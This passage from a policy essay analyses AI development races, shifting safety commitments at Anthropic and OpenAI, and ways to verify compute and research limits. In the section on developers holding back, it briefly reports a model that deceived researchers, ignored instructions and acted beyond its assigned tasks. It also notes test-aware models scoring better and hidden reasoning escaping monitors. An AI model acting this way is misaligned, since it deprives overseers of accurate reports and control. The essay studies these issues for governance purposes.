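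s = µ / (e × n).

If µ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. The formulas for the other cases are longer, but all three give the chance of disaster. The results below are for µ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
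| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility both make disaster more likely here. But extra teams can make disaster less likely when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The strongest team then always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it leads the runner-up by Δ, its safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e measures the hostility between teams. With fully hostile teams (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the winner's AI would be safe only 20% of the time. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead leaves room for safety, but suggests that a narrow one leaves very little.

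The pretraining loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published help rivals see how close they are, which is dangerous according to this model. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and real developers could hardly agree to slow down if they knew nothing about one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. They would prefer to reduce hostility through joint projects and shared discoveries, and to reduce the number of teams by encouraging mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a pledge by the winner to share its gains. This would make losing less bad, which amounts to lowering e.

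In some models of an AI race, restraint never survives. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses for safety while the other continues always loses by this measure, so both reduce safety to the lowest workable level. The formula omits disaster on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a later one. Leaders may well think this way, but a leader who counted disaster as a loss would not always want to race.

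### Errors of judgement

Restraint can also fail among people who aren't competing. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, and some estimates are too high. The step happens if even one person thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

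The danger grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose the true value of the step is −1, and each person's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many settlers could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm" imported a dozen or two for hunting.

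If the step is training an AI system that might escape control, caution at most companies doesn't help if the least worried one goes ahead. The formula probably overstates how much each extra company adds to the risk, because it treats their errors as independent. AI developers read much of the same research and may all be wrong in the same way. But people who think building advanced AI is too dangerous seldom found companies to build it, so the developers' estimates may lean towards optimism.

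Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people become less willing to act alone when any one of them could take a step that affects everyone. They can share their evidence, or each can require a higher estimated value before acting. In a version of the mathematical model where good and bad steps are equally common, two people do best if each acts only when the estimated value is above 0.54, and four people if it is above 1. A developer that followed this principle would treat a rival's decision to hold back an AI model as evidence of danger, but in a commercial race it is more likely to see that decision as an opportunity.

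The curse can also spoil good initiatives that need everyone's consent, as sometimes happens with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Likewise, if a voluntary slowdown works only when every developer joins, one company that wrongly considers it unnecessary can end it.

### A race between two developers

A small example can show how much depends on the value of losing. Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. Each values winning at 100 and a disaster at 0. If both slow down, they are equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If both race, they are again equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

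Suppose first that losing safely, meaning losing to a rival whose AI works as intended, is also worth 0. A developer that races against a restrained rival avoids disaster 60% of the time and wins in 90% of those cases, so racing is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54. The table gives one developer's average result in each situation for three values of losing safely.

| Value of losing safely | Both slow down | It races, its rival slows | It slows, its rival races | Both race |
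|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 54 | 6 | 25 |
| 50 | 67.5 | 57 | 33 | 37.5 |
| 80 | 81 | 58.8 | 49.2 | 45 |

If losing is worth 0, racing is the better choice whether the other developer slows down (54 against 45) or races (25 against 6). Both therefore race and get 25 each, although both would have got 45 by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep theirs. Enforcement would solve it if racing carried an expected penalty of 20 points, because slowing down would then be the better choice in both cases.

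If losing is worth 50, each developer prefers to slow down if the other does (67.5 against 57), but to race if the other races (37.5 against 33). Mutual restraint is then stable, but it requires some trust. In this example the amount is modest, because slowing down is the better bet for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to do the same. If losing is worth 80, slowing down is better even when the rival races. With these odds, racing is better whatever the rival does if losing is worth less than about 23, and slowing down is better whatever the rival does if losing is worth more than about 66.

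These values correspond to hostility in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a value of 0 means e = 1 and a value of 80 means e = 0.2. They depend on takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, losing might still be worth a good deal, because the second company could keep its customers, copy the leader's methods and perhaps overtake it later. In a fast takeoff that gave the first developer a decisive advantage, the loser might be left with almost nothing, which would move the same race towards the top row, where only enforcement helps. A government that expected to lose its independence to a rival state would also be near the top row, whatever it thought of the rival's safety precautions.

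The estimated risk matters as well as the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a repeated game in which unsafe development is faster, but the player may lose all its winnings. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, unsafe play is the only stable outcome when the maximum risk is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, both outcomes are stable, and above 92% only safe play is. The experiment's main finding is that players took the unsafe option when they fell behind. This suggests that developers in second or third place are the ones to worry about, though people playing for small stakes may not behave like company directors.

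### How repeated rounds help

A developer that races now may later want its rivals to show restraint. Suppose the top row shows the points each developer gets from one generation of models, and that the contest may continue for further rounds. If one developer races while the other slows down, it gains 9 points (54 instead of 45). If its rival then races in every later round, the first developer loses 20 points in each (25 instead of 45). Racing leaves it worse off on average if the chance of another round, after each one, is above 31%. Even developers that place no value on losing could then restrain each other without a law.

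The threat of punishment works only while nobody knows which round is the last. Both developers would race in a known final round because no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before it, or in any earlier round. Designers of race experiments therefore often hide when the game will end. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race that has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

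The threat is also weaker when rivals are slow to notice racing. If a rival needs three rounds to discover that the other developer is racing, the chance of another round required for restraint to hold rises from 31% to 68%. Developers can already hide what they have, because they use their newest models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that see their rivals' internal capabilities only after a lag.

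In a fast takeoff, companies might train many generations of models, but people would have few chances to see what a rival had done and respond. If takeoff lasted six weeks and evidence of cheating took two months to appear, rivals could not respond until takeoff was over. A decisive winner would also have no reason to fear retaliation. Reciprocity is therefore most useful before takeoff, when companies expect to keep dealing with each other, and becomes less useful as they start to think that the current round may decide the winner.

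The chance of being caught can also deter a developer directly. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another repeated model, companies share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers abandon any company found to be unsafe. With two companies, one that cuts corners and moves 1.5 times as fast gets 60% of the market instead of half. Ignoring the cost of precautions, a 17% chance of being found out cancels this advantage. But that calculation covers only the income a company earns during the race, and a company might accept losing some customers if it expected to win the final prize.

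### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test because the company publishes every version with a list of changes. The first, in September 2023, set capability thresholds and required stricter safeguards for any model that reached them. Under the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. This promise did not depend on what other companies did, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

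Anthropic replaced the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, calls this a collective action problem because, if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between keeping its word and falling behind.

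Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It had expected clear evidence of danger at each threshold, which it hoped would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

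Ambiguous evidence makes restraint harder, an effect the race models omit. Developers who disagree about the danger can each act on their own estimate, as in the unilateralist's curse, and faster progress leaves less time to settle the disagreement before the next AI model arrives.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also contains promises that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research. The promise to match a competitor's better safeguard is not limited to these models.

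| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can contain the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
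| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises resemble the strategy that works in the middle row of the two-developer example, where slowing down is the better choice if the other side does too. But they don't cover a close race against even one careless rival, which is when a company is most tempted to keep going. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first promise might seldom apply. If several companies adopted the second promise and each waited for strong evidence about the others, none would have to move first. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it can interpret that statement of intent as it likes.

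One defender of the change, an Anthropic insider, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. If so, rivals never had a firm promise to rely on. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has given up hard commitments, but thinks breaking one officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also prefer honesty to promises a company will not keep, but fear that other developers will respond by weakening their own commitments.

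### Pledges that spread and pledges that companies kept

The policy did influence other companies before it changed. Within a few months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU later began to require such documents by law. This is a better example of a race to the top than Amodei's stories about recruits. But a company can publish a framework without slowing down, provided it doesn't expect to reach the thresholds soon or can change them once it reaches them.

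In 2025, OpenAI made its standards depend on its rivals' standards, before Anthropic did the same. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "more protective".

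These conditions make it hard for OpenAI to relax its standards quietly, but they may not keep the standards high. If a rival's model already gives useful help to someone making a weapon, a second model that does the same adds little to the overall risk. OpenAI could honestly conclude that it met the condition, and the next company could reason the same way. The least careful developer would then lower the standard for all of them, even if none of the others wanted to race.

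Companies have kept some demanding promises. Anthropic applied the safeguards it had promised against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and says that having to meet its own standard made it develop better filters for dangerous content. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that could find ways around those filters at least as well as all participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months before the target date. However, the company judged its own success, and improving a filter doesn't require it to give up a lead over competitors.

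The company has also loosened other commitments less visibly. In 2024 it doubled the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because, it said, frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level of capability. These reasons may be sound, but the company was deciding how strict its own requirements should be. Other revisions made its commitments stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

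Anthropic has not yet added its newest steps to the policy. On 2 December, two days after Amodei announced the 14-day wait, the company still listed the July version as current. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalize the steps over time. Until then, Anthropic could end the wait without publishing a revision.

Written promises also depend on whether managers listen to the people who check them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The later *New York Times* investigation found that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security, which suggests that the problem continued. These reports don't prove that competition was the cause, since managers can also dismiss warnings because they disagree with them. But one would expect a company in a hurry to shorten its reviews, and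 outsiders can't easily see that in a published policy.

### When developers held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that during internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

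The decision is good evidence that a leading developer will give up a launch when its own tests go badly. It is weaker evidence that a developer would show restraint when safety and profit conflict, as they would if a model worked very well for customers but was dangerous to use for building the next one. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had something new. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November, so the decision delayed the company by several weeks at most. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so withholding it made sense for both safety and profit. Declining to release a model also does not by itself stop its developer from using it internally.

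Anthropic's pause in training over the summer and its six-week delay in November were closer to that harder test, because they slowed work on future models. Anthropic took both steps without waiting for a rival to promise the same. But it had other reasons to act. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the November announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, whom the company had once counted as its closest allies.

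These decisions show that the leading companies are not yet in the top row of the example, where a developer would never slow down alone. This may be because developers lose little by delaying a few weeks at the current pace, or because the security incidents of 2026 made racing look more dangerous for the developer that races. Suppose that losing is still worth nothing, but developers now believe that the chance of disaster is 60% if one of them races and 70% if both do. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 36 instead of 54, which is less than the 45 from mutual restraint. A developer that trusts its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too, even without a new law, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a problem of trust.

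Slowing down against a rival that races would still be a mistake in this version (4 against 15). A developer would have to be at least 55% sure that its rival would hold back before it slowed down itself, almost twice as sure as in the middle row. Fear of disaster can therefore make companies willing to hold back together, but each would need good evidence of what the others were doing inside their data centres.

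## Whether a limit on AI progress can be checked

Developers and governments need a way to check whether their rivals have slowed down if their own slowdown depends on it. For AI, this means finding the chips and establishing what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied both problems for MIRI, assuming that a cheat might have a government's resources. They conclude that states could probably verify many agreements, even soon, if leaders were committed and the monitored countries cooperated to some extent. But most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. Until those are ready, inspectors would have to rely on more intrusive access, such as visits to data centres.

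### Finding the chips

Chip production is the easiest stage to watch because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory, count the ones already in data centres, and install cameras to check that they stay there. These checks need no new technology, but they can miss smuggled chips and chips sold before the count began. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the other 10,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under eight months at half their maximum speed.

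Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would spare countries some inspections and reveal only roughly where each chip was. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips will probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

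Electricity use is a cruder signal. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations would take about 26,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, and the chips alone would draw about 18 megawatts. A grid operator would notice that load but could not tell from it what the chips were computing. A violator could also divide the work among many small sites, each of which might look like an ordinary server room. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, and warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

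### Establishing what the chips are doing

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early system for checking training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and their owner would keep records of each training run. Inspectors could then check whether the recorded training would have produced the snapshots.

In the broader method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre registers all its work and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors repeat a random sample of the registered jobs to see whether the results match. Sampling works well against large violations. If an operator disguised a training run as 500 ordinary jobs and inspectors repeated 1% of all jobs, they would have about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of missing every false entry. But repeating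 a job exposes its code and data, so it has to happen on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Another method limits how much data can flow between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself, whereas a chatbot's answer is only a few words. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside, so the group could serve customers but not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. Training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective. The limit would also do little to stop AI research agents, since running an agent looks much like serving a customer.

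A secure processor attached to each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with its declared work without revealing either to inspectors. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Measuring power use is less intrusive, but they doubt it could reliably distinguish training from other work if a government tried to disguise the training.

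*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification because any single method can fail. One is built into the chips, two use separate devices such as network taps and physical sensors, and three rely on people. If each layer missed a violation half the time and their failures were independent, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. The failures would probably be related, though, because a government that could tamper with chips might also tamper with the sensors beside them and intimidate witnesses.

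### People and finished models

Interviews and whistleblower programmes are available now, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective because they have strong precedents and can cover almost any claim, including whether a company has an undeclared project. But a violator can tell only a few loyal people about the project, and this becomes easier as AI does more of the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but perhaps as hard as alignment for more capable ones.

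Anyone can test a public model, but an inspector who sees only public models can miss better ones that the developer has not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the data that Kaplan published for Anthropic, includes three unreleased models. The one from November scores 186.3 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index, while Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, scores 179.4. If Anthropic's version is comparable to Epoch's, that gap equals about six months of progress at the rate Epoch has measured since 2024.

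Inspectors who gain access to an internal model also need to know that it is the one the developer uses. Some chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved, which could show that the tested model is the one in use. Simple versions of this check may be available soon, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a state. Even when a test is secure, its value depends on the questions in it, and researchers still have no reliable test for many of the properties that matter.

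### How better software erodes compute thresholds

A compute threshold is easy to check because inspectors can work out the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they run. But the threshold tracks danger only while a given ability takes the same amount of computing to train. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The table applies this rate to an ability that now takes 10^26 operations to train, assuming a 90-day run on H100s at half speed.

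| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Power drawn by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 26,000 | 18 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,300 | 3 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 720 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 2.6 | 10^24 | 260 | 0.2 megawatts |

After about 2.6 years, the run would fall below the highest training limit in the MIRI draft treaty. A little over four years from now, 16 H100s could complete it in 90 days, and the draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored.

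The rate is uncertain. The hundredfold fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take 4.2 years at threefold a year, the rate the MIRI draft assumes, and two years at tenfold. The table may also overstate the danger from small hidden clusters, because the scale-dependent algorithms that Davidson describes would help those clusters less.

Kaplan's figures suggest that the threshold in California's SB 53, 10^26 operations to train a model, is already becoming less effective. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer could remain at the frontier without any single run exceeding the threshold, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement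 learning. A threshold for single training runs leaves out much of this computing.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the largest ones may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Another commenter concluded more narrowly that secret projects are easier than treaty designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because counting chips would still make large secret projects difficult, but each year of better algorithms would let a smaller project succeed.

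### Thresholds that fall over time

A government could lower the threshold every year to compensate. At a sixfold annual gain, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^22 in five years. The rule would then cover far more companies and universities, most of them far from the frontier. Someone would also have to estimate the rate of improvement, which depends on algorithms that companies keep secret.

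Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. He also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

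David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said this was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models. McCandlish and Sacks want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the leading developers should rise as they train larger models, while one meant to catch every model with a dangerous ability should fall as that ability takes less compute. A single number cannot do both, so a law might identify the leading developers by their spending and use another measure to identify dangerous models.

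### Limits on measured capability

Regulators could instead measure what models can do. Pachocki has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under the plan, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike benchmark scores, loss doesn't reach a maximum, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also falls when algorithms improve, so it would reflect progress that a compute threshold misses. Tenobrus of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is unsure that loss is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone.

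Kaplan argues that a limit based only on loss would fail because loss does not measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, while o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A rule forbidding losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

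Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could make it look worse without harming the finished product by changing how pretraining ends or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan thinks general ability would be harder to hide, because a developer would have to make the product worse or lie about what it can do, and an auditor could catch that lie more easily.

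His other concern is that developers would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the smallest had a misalignment score of 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. The largest model also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which could have improved its score. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because models with more of it can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for monitors to read.

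Limits based on tests of finished models would include the effects of reinforcement learning, but the results would depend on the tools and instructions each model receives. Anthropic's published comparison, for example, tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A company facing a legal limit would have a reason to test its model in a weaker configuration, and if the model were only used internally, there would be no paying customers to notice the difference. Tests are also getting harder to build, as Kinniment and colleagues found for the abilities most relevant to AI research. Finally, testing a finished model can reveal that it is dangerous only after it exists and somebody could steal or use it.

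Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how much people still take part in it. The combination would be harder to manipulate than any single number, but also harder to write into law, because the measures will sometimes conflict and a regulator will have to decide which one matters.

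### Limits on research and on AI's part in it

A rule could also limit the research itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes to making AI more capable. In one example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its computing this way. Under pacing, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

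To let outsiders check that it is keeping to the limit, each company would log every computing job with the chips it used, how long it ran and who or what started it. The company would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks) and have an outside auditor verify them. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, so outsiders could judge whether it had classified them honestly.

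Dean and Larsen admit that this basic version could not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They worry most that a company would use computers outside the log or misclassify capabilities research. They argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of all the company's computing, a company reporting 20% might really be using 26%, still far below 66%. The estimate comes from the scheme's designers, and no company has yet tried to cheat the scheme.

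Capabilities research is also hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research. They propose exceptions so that companies could still do safety research and serve customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than exempt useful capabilities work. This makes cheating harder, but it could also discourage safety research that happens to improve models.

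Other rules would restrict how much of the research AI does. Narayanan thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, is a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. He expects people to remain necessary for the parts of research that are hard to specify as tasks, and considers this human bottleneck essential for control. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record which agent started each job and which further agents and jobs it started. They could help detect a closed loop by revealing long chains of jobs without a human decision. They could also show whether a developer had used a new model for research during a mandatory waiting period.

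A numerical limit on AI's contribution would be much harder to enforce. Companies could keep a person formally in charge of each project, even if that person approved whatever the AI proposed. The overall speed-up is also hard to measure precisely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic had an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Under a legal limit of 1.5 times, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying, despite unusually good access.

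### Evaluators inside a developer

Embedded evaluators could find out some things that can't be learned from sensors or logs. They could ask researchers whether they understood the changes an AI system had made, see whether human approval was a formality, and test models the public didn't know about. Anthropic has already let such evaluators in, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has committed to doing the same.

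Amodei compares evaluators stationed at AI companies to the supervisors inside banks, who can miss serious problems despite being on site. In 2012, traders at JPMorgan Chase's London office lost more than $6 billion, although a US regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had dozens of examiners stationed at the bank. A Senate investigation found in 2013 that the bank had omitted important information about the trades from its reports, and that the regulator had failed to follow up when the bank's own reports showed that the traders had breached risk limits. Evaluators at an AI company could also be given incomplete information or fail to follow up on signs of a problem.

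METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what outsiders would learn from evaluators. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the assessment, but METR had secured the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers could therefore see how much of the case they had to take on trust. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would still have to rely on METR's judgement.

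Evaluators at one site also cannot rule out a project somewhere else. A developer might rent chips through another company or move sensitive work to a team that the evaluators never meet. Evaluators would therefore be more useful alongside compute accounting, such as checks of the developer's chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use.

### A takeoff driven by software alone

A software intelligence explosion would need no new chips, so many of the best methods for finding large projects would reveal very little about it.

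| What verifiers watch | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Chip sales and electricity use | Little or no change |
| Size of training runs | Possibly no change, because better models might need no more computing |
| Work running on the chips | A shift from serving customers to research, if the records were honest |
| Public models | Nothing until the developer released a better one |
| Tests of internal models | Larger or more frequent gains, visible after each model's training |
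| People and decisions inside the developer | AI taking over research choices, if evaluators had full access |

A cap on research computing would slow such a takeoff but might not stop it. If software became 32 times as efficient, the 20% share in Dean and Larsen's example could do 6.4 times as much as all the company's chips could before. To lower the cap at the right rate, the regulator would need someone inside the company to measure how quickly efficiency was rising.

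Within one country, a government could require that access. It could demand records, question employees under oath and prosecute executives who lied. Dean and Larsen would first put the computing totals in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with stronger penalties. Inspectors would mainly have to detect deception by a company, which cannot easily forge its suppliers' invoices or its electricity records.

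If rival states agree to a limit, the violator might be a government, which has its own intelligence service and controls the local courts and power grid. An employee who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors could be charged with treason. Each side might also suspect the other of building hidden functions into the monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, would mean that fewer governments had to take part, but would not make the remaining ones trust each other.

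Rival countries would probably find it easiest to let each other count chips. This reveals few secrets, but it would give little sign of a takeoff driven by software. Evaluators would be much more likely to notice one, but they would see the algorithms that each country most wants to protect, and Anthropic was unwilling to publish much of that kind of evidence even in its own country. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day examine each country's secrets and report only whether that country had complied. That would require favourable advances in AI, and both governments would need good reason to believe that the system was aligned and that nobody had tampered with it.

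## Whether institutions can act in time

Even limits that inspectors can check are useless if governments adopt them after takeoff is over. Legislators debate for months, courts wait for evidence, and diplomats need instructions from home. In a transition lasting days or weeks, neither governments nor companies could respond before superintelligence arrived. Some people conclude that governance matters only if takeoff is slow.

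The slowness of institutions is a strong reason not to rely on decisions made during takeoff, but rules could already be in force by then. Such rules can determine who may train the most capable systems, which tests the systems must pass, how well companies must guard them, and whether anyone may hand AI research over to AI. A building code protects people in a thirty-second earthquake, although no inspector could do anything useful in that time. Tight security or a cap on computing power might even prevent some takeoffs from starting.

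The rules governments need depend on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training produces well-behaved systems, governments mainly have to keep people and AI systems cooperating under agreed rules. If alignment takes deliberate effort, they have to make sure every early system is built with that effort, since one careless developer could cause a disaster. If alignment requires methods nobody has invented yet, they have to prevent almost every attempt to build such systems. Fast takeoff and difficult alignment probably go together, because a sudden jump in ability leaves researchers less time and may break safety methods that worked on weaker systems. Rules passed in advance would then matter most where they had to be strictest, and strict rules are the hardest to pass before anyone has seen the danger. The start date also matters, since lawmakers would have more time to prepare for a one-month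 takeoff in 2035 than for a one-year takeoff next spring.

### How long laws and treaties take

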